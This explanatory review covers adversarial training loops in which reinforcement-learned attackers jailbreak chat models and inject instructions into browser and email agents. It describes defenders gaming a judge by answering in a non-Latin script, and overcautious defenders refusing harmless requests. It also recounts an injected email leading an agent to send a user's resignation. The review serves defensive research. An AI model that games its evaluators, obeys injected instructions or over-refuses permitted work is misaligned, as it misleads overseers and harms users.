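In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published AdvGRPO, which trains both the attacker and the defender with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average.

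For each harmful objective, the attacker writes eight prompts and the defender answers each one. GPT-4.1, the judge, rates every answer from 0 to 10 for how closely it matches the objective (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d):

attack score = a(c + d) / 200

An answer with ratings of 10, 6 and 8 scores 0.7, while a refusal scores about zero. The attacker's reward is this score, and the defender's is 1 minus the score. The formula may encourage refusals, because a detailed but harmless answer can score up to 0.5 if the judge considers it fully on topic. The defender would then earn as little as 0.5, compared with about 1 for a refusal.

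The size and direction of each update depend on the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four attempts with attack scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the attacker's advantages are 1.73 for the successful prompt and −0.58 for each of the others. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A defender that already refuses every harmless request would therefore learn nothing from those requests, so they have to influence its training before it starts refusing them all.

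The attacker also receives a prompt score, which measures whether its prompt is coherent, pursues the objective and follows instructions. If the two scores were added directly, the one that varies more would dominate. Suppose two prompts have attack scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and prompt scores of 0.50 and 0.54. With a weight of 0.5 on the prompt score, the totals are 1.15 and 0.37, and the prompt score has almost no influence. AdvGRPO instead calculates advantages for each score separately before combining them. The attack advantages are +1 and −1 and the prompt advantages are −1 and +1, so the weighted totals are +0.5 and −0.5. This preserves the prompt score's intended influence, but a trivial difference between two prompts can count as much as a large one.

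Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed checks against gaming the judge. For example, the defender's reward drops to zero if it answers an English objective largely in a non-Latin script.

The attacker first trains alone for 200 steps, so that it is already effective when the defender starts to learn. The two models then take turns training, ten steps each, for up to 500 steps in total. Half the objectives in each defender batch are harmless. For these, the defender's reward is a helpfulness score, calculated as relevance times detail, so a refusal scores zero.

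### Safety, refusals and general ability

The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with defenders that two earlier methods trained from the same model. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, while AdvGame trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs.

The first four columns of the table show how often each defender complied with harmful requests from four test sets. The next two show how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the last gives its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

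| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 73.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% |
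| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 73.3% |

AdvGame produced the safest defender, but that defender refused 19% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 6% for the AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker. The same AdvGRPO defender refused 11% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, twice as many as AdvGame's. Training against the larger attacker made the AdvGRPO defender safer on all four harmful sets, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. AdvGRPO hardly changed the defender's general ability, while Self-RedTeam lowered its defender's score on a test of scientific reasoning by ten percentage points.

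Each AdvGRPO result in the table comes from a single training run. The defenders trained only against single prompts, although the same method produced stronger attackers when they could send more than one prompt. Against GPT-4.1, the 14B attacker succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench objectives with one prompt and 91% over several turns.

To test which parts of the method mattered, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. Without the curriculum, average compliance with harmful WildJailbreak requests rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and without separate reward channels it rose to 30.4%. Switching between the models after every step instead of every ten raised it only to 22.9%. They conclude that the curriculum and the separate channels are especially important. The direction of the results supports this, but the standard deviation across runs was about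 15 points both without the curriculum and without the separate channels, so three runs are too few to rule out chance.

The curriculum is likely to help, because when both models start untrained, the defender soon wins almost every exchange. Refusing a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one, so the attacker's scores are nearly all zero and give it little to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes the same problem in attacks on the strongest commercial models, where an untrained attacker may fail every time, and solves it by training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models.

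### Attacks become more alike

The AdvGRPO defenders still complied with about a quarter of the requests in DAN, a collection of prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker had settled on too few approaches to prepare the defenders for these prompts.

Tava, also at Microsoft, tested in November 2026 whether this narrowing would happen again with a different defender and a reward for success alone. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round, or 24 and 12 in all. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that were not in its training data. An encoder turned the attacks into embeddings, and Tava calculated

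attack diversity retention = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where d_b(u) is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of attacks for request b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. If the averages for two requests fall from 0.20 and 0.24 to 0.12 and 0.16, the attacker has kept 0.28/0.44 = 0.64 of its diversity.

Each cell in the table gives this measure, followed by the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded. The success rates are for attacks on the original defender, so they show only how the attacker changed.

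| | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.00 / 4% | 1.08 / 42% | 0.67 / 92% | 0.63 / 85% |
| Run 2 | 1.00 / 0% | 0.84 / 4% | 0.77 / 38% | 0.61 / 58% |
| Run 3 | 1.00 / 0% | 0.79 / 35% | 0.79 / 58% | 0.63 / 77% |

The attacker's success rate kept rising while the diversity of its attacks fell, except for a late dip in success in run 1 that amounts to two of the 26 requests. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady progress. One broad approach accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes but 63% of the successes late in training.

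The diversity loss is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length may explain about a fifth of the loss. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, so the reported error margins are somewhat too narrow.

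### Where the narrowing starts

The defender may be one cause of the drop in attack diversity, because fewer attacks work as it learns to resist some of them. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this by running the loop once as before, once with a fixed defender, and once with the attacker's learning rate halved.

| | Diversity kept after 12 attacker updates | After 24 | Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 |
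|---|---|---|---|
| Both models trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner when the defender never changed than when it did, so a changing defender isn't necessary for the narrowing and may delay it. Halving the learning rate also delayed the narrowing, but it slowed the attacker's learning too.

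The evidence suggests that the reward makes the attacks more alike. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded. A reward for success alone makes such attacks more common in the next batch. By the end of the run in which both models trained, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words.

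This explanation fits the records, but Tava didn't change the reward to test it. Each version also ran only once. The runs with a trained and a fixed defender had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 after the second. The gap of 0.39 after 12 updates is larger, but measuring the delay would require several more runs.

### Remedies for the narrowing

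Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's wording less predictable by rewarding entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker mostly found new phrasings for the same few approaches, and a larger reward made its text incoherent. A different method, which stabilises entropy, left the success rate and average distance almost unchanged.

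Rewarding differences between whole attacks is more direct, but when Padmakumar and colleagues tried it, training collapsed in the configuration that had otherwise worked best.

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded diversity only in attacks that worked. Their attacker scored 0.363 for diversity, compared with 0.174 for an earlier attacker with a similar success rate. When they removed the success requirement in a smaller test, diversity rose further but the success rate fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

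A more varied attacker is useful for training only if it produces a better defender. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested this for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. It used two existing methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to train attackers against the same small model, then trained the model separately on each attacker's successful attacks. PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and RL-Hammer's 33.39%. But the model trained on PISmith's attacks was the weaker defender. It failed 47.5% of the time against the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

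The comparison shows that a more successful attacker can be less useful for training the defender, much as a higher p in the cost formula doesn't help if u falls further. It covers only two methods on one model, so it can't prove that variety made the difference.

PIPETTE breaks each attack into reusable components and gives an extra reward to successful attacks that can't be explained by the components found so far. To train the defender, it assigns credit to individual tokens, discouraging those that follow the injected instruction and reinforcing those that the user's task needs. With only a single score for a whole task, the agent can't tell which step went wrong and may learn to abandon any task that looks suspicious. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as managing email, attacks that adapted to the defender succeeded 0% to 10% of the time across three models. The agents still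 completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

An archive of past attacks can also preserve variety. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes a loop that stores every successful attack and trains each new defender on the whole collection, along with harmless data. The defender keeps training on old attacks after the attacker stops using them, but the archive can't include approaches that the attacker never tried.

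### Browser agents

Prompt injection is especially dangerous for an agent that controls a browser, because the agent can send email or move money in the user's name. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a loop for the agent in the Atlas browser.

OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write the injections. Before finalizing a test, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts what the agent would do and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. The record contains much more information than a pass or fail result, such as the point at which the agent detected a problem. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's private reasoning.

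OpenAI then keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. In one published example, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation instead. A newly found class of attacks prompted a security update that gave every Atlas user a retrained agent.

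OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Its post gives no failure rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much the loop helped. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the retrained agent ignores harmless email instructions that the user wanted it to follow.

*SecPO* (2026) reports such failure rates for a different agent. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, using both adversarial training and a new training objective. With up to 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack they tried succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign. The number of attempts matters because even if each one had only an independent 0.1% chance of working, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed on 55% of tasks.

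### Code

In programming, the test generator can be the model the developer wants to improve. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to find bugs in programs written by language models. The generator receives a task and a faulty program, then writes an input and the output that a correct program should give. Its reward has three equal parts: one for the right format, one for a correct expected output, and one for exposing the bug, which counts only if the expected output is correct. A reference program checks the expected output.

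As the generator improves, the loop supplies bugs that are harder to catch. When the generator catches a bug, GPT-4o-mini writes new solutions to the same task until one passes the generator's test but fails a set of human-written tests. That solution replaces the old one in the training data. Li and colleagues wanted the generator to learn from mistakes that a model makes naturally, so they did not ask GPT-4o-mini to plant bugs.

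The table shows results on 911 faulty programs. UTGen is an earlier generator that learned from a fixed set of examples.

| Test generator | Correct expected output | Correct output and bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen without the loop | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen with the loop | 74.4% | 37.0% |

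Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the original bugs. Adding the loop exposed bugs in 27 more of the 911 programs, and part of that difference could be due to chance. Among the hardest third of the programs, the share with exposed bugs rose from 18.4% to 21.1%.

Searching longer for hard bugs brought little benefit. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 attempts per bug, the share of training programs that the search had made harder rose from 17.1% to 23.7%. The generator's inputs triggered bugs slightly more often (49.9%, up from 48.0%), but its expected outputs were correct less often (70.7%, down from 74.1%). Inputs that trigger subtle bugs are often unusual cases whose correct output is hard to predict. The longer search is therefore more useful to developers who have a reference program, since they can calculate the correct outputs and need only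 the inputs.

GPT-4o-mini isn't trained during this process, so it can't start producing only one kind of bug, as a trained attacker might. But the generator is exposed only to mistakes that GPT-4o-mini tends to make.

### Driving

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, built a similar curriculum from simulated traffic. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current driving policy in a set of recorded scenes.
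2. Pick a few nearby vehicles that often come close to colliding, leaving out parked cars and others that couldn't plausibly interfere.
3. Use a diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic to generate new paths, steering those vehicles towards a collision and penalising paths that break physical or traffic rules.
4. Simulate the new scenes and train the policy on the results.

The steering starts weak, to expose basic errors in nearly normal traffic, and becomes stronger in later rounds. In tests of the generator alone, 60.3% of its scenes ended in a collision, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method. Vehicles left the road in 0.14% of cases, compared with 3.31%.

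Guo and colleagues then retrained a rule-based driving policy. On the scenes used for tuning, collisions fell by 100% with gentle steering and by 43% with stronger steering. On scenes held out from tuning, they fell by between 30% and 37.5%, which is the better estimate of what the policy learned.

The car may have become safer partly by driving more timidly. On the held-out scenes, its average acceleration fell by 98% and 131% at the two steering strengths. A fall of more than 100% is possible only if braking counts as negative acceleration, so in the second case the car was apparently slowing down on average. Guo and colleagues also interpret the change as more conservative driving. AdvGRPO has a protection against the equivalent problem in chatbots, refusing every suspicious request, but this loop has no such protection against a car that brakes at every uncertainty. The published algorithm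 trains the policy only on adversarial scenes, and none of the study's metrics measures how far the car travels. An obvious next step would be to mix in ordinary scenes and reward progress along the route.

### How the oracle and the cost of a run shape the loop

A less reliable oracle needs more safeguards. AdvGRPO needs several scores and fixed checks because its attacker could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Tava's explanation for the narrowing remains unsettled, partly because the favoured attacks may simply get high scores from the judge. ATGen can rely on a reference program and simple rewards, but only for tasks that already have a correct solution.

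A simulator detects collisions reliably but doesn't show whether a careful driver could have avoided them, so most of the work in the driving loop goes into keeping the traffic realistic. A program can often check whether a browser agent sent a forbidden email, though OpenAI doesn't say how it scores its attacks.

The time and money each attack takes limit how much trial and error the attacker can do. Each of Tava's first three runs used 36,864 training attacks. That many attacks would take about an hour if the target is a program that runs in a tenth of a second, ten hours if it is a chatbot whose reply and score take one second, and 128 days on one machine if each attack involves a five-minute browser task. Running tasks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing cost.

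When runs take a lot of time or computing power, each one has to provide more information for training. OpenAI's attacker uses a full record of the agent's behaviour, and the driving loop uses one ordinary run to decide which vehicles to steer. Both depend on a simulator, so they may miss failures that occur only on real websites or roads. Code runs quickly enough to test without a simulator, but the demanding step in ATGen is finding a harder bug, which can take 10 to 30 new programs from a language model. Since the loop added only three percentage points in ATGen, a developer with a small budget could reasonably stop after ordinary reinforcement learning.
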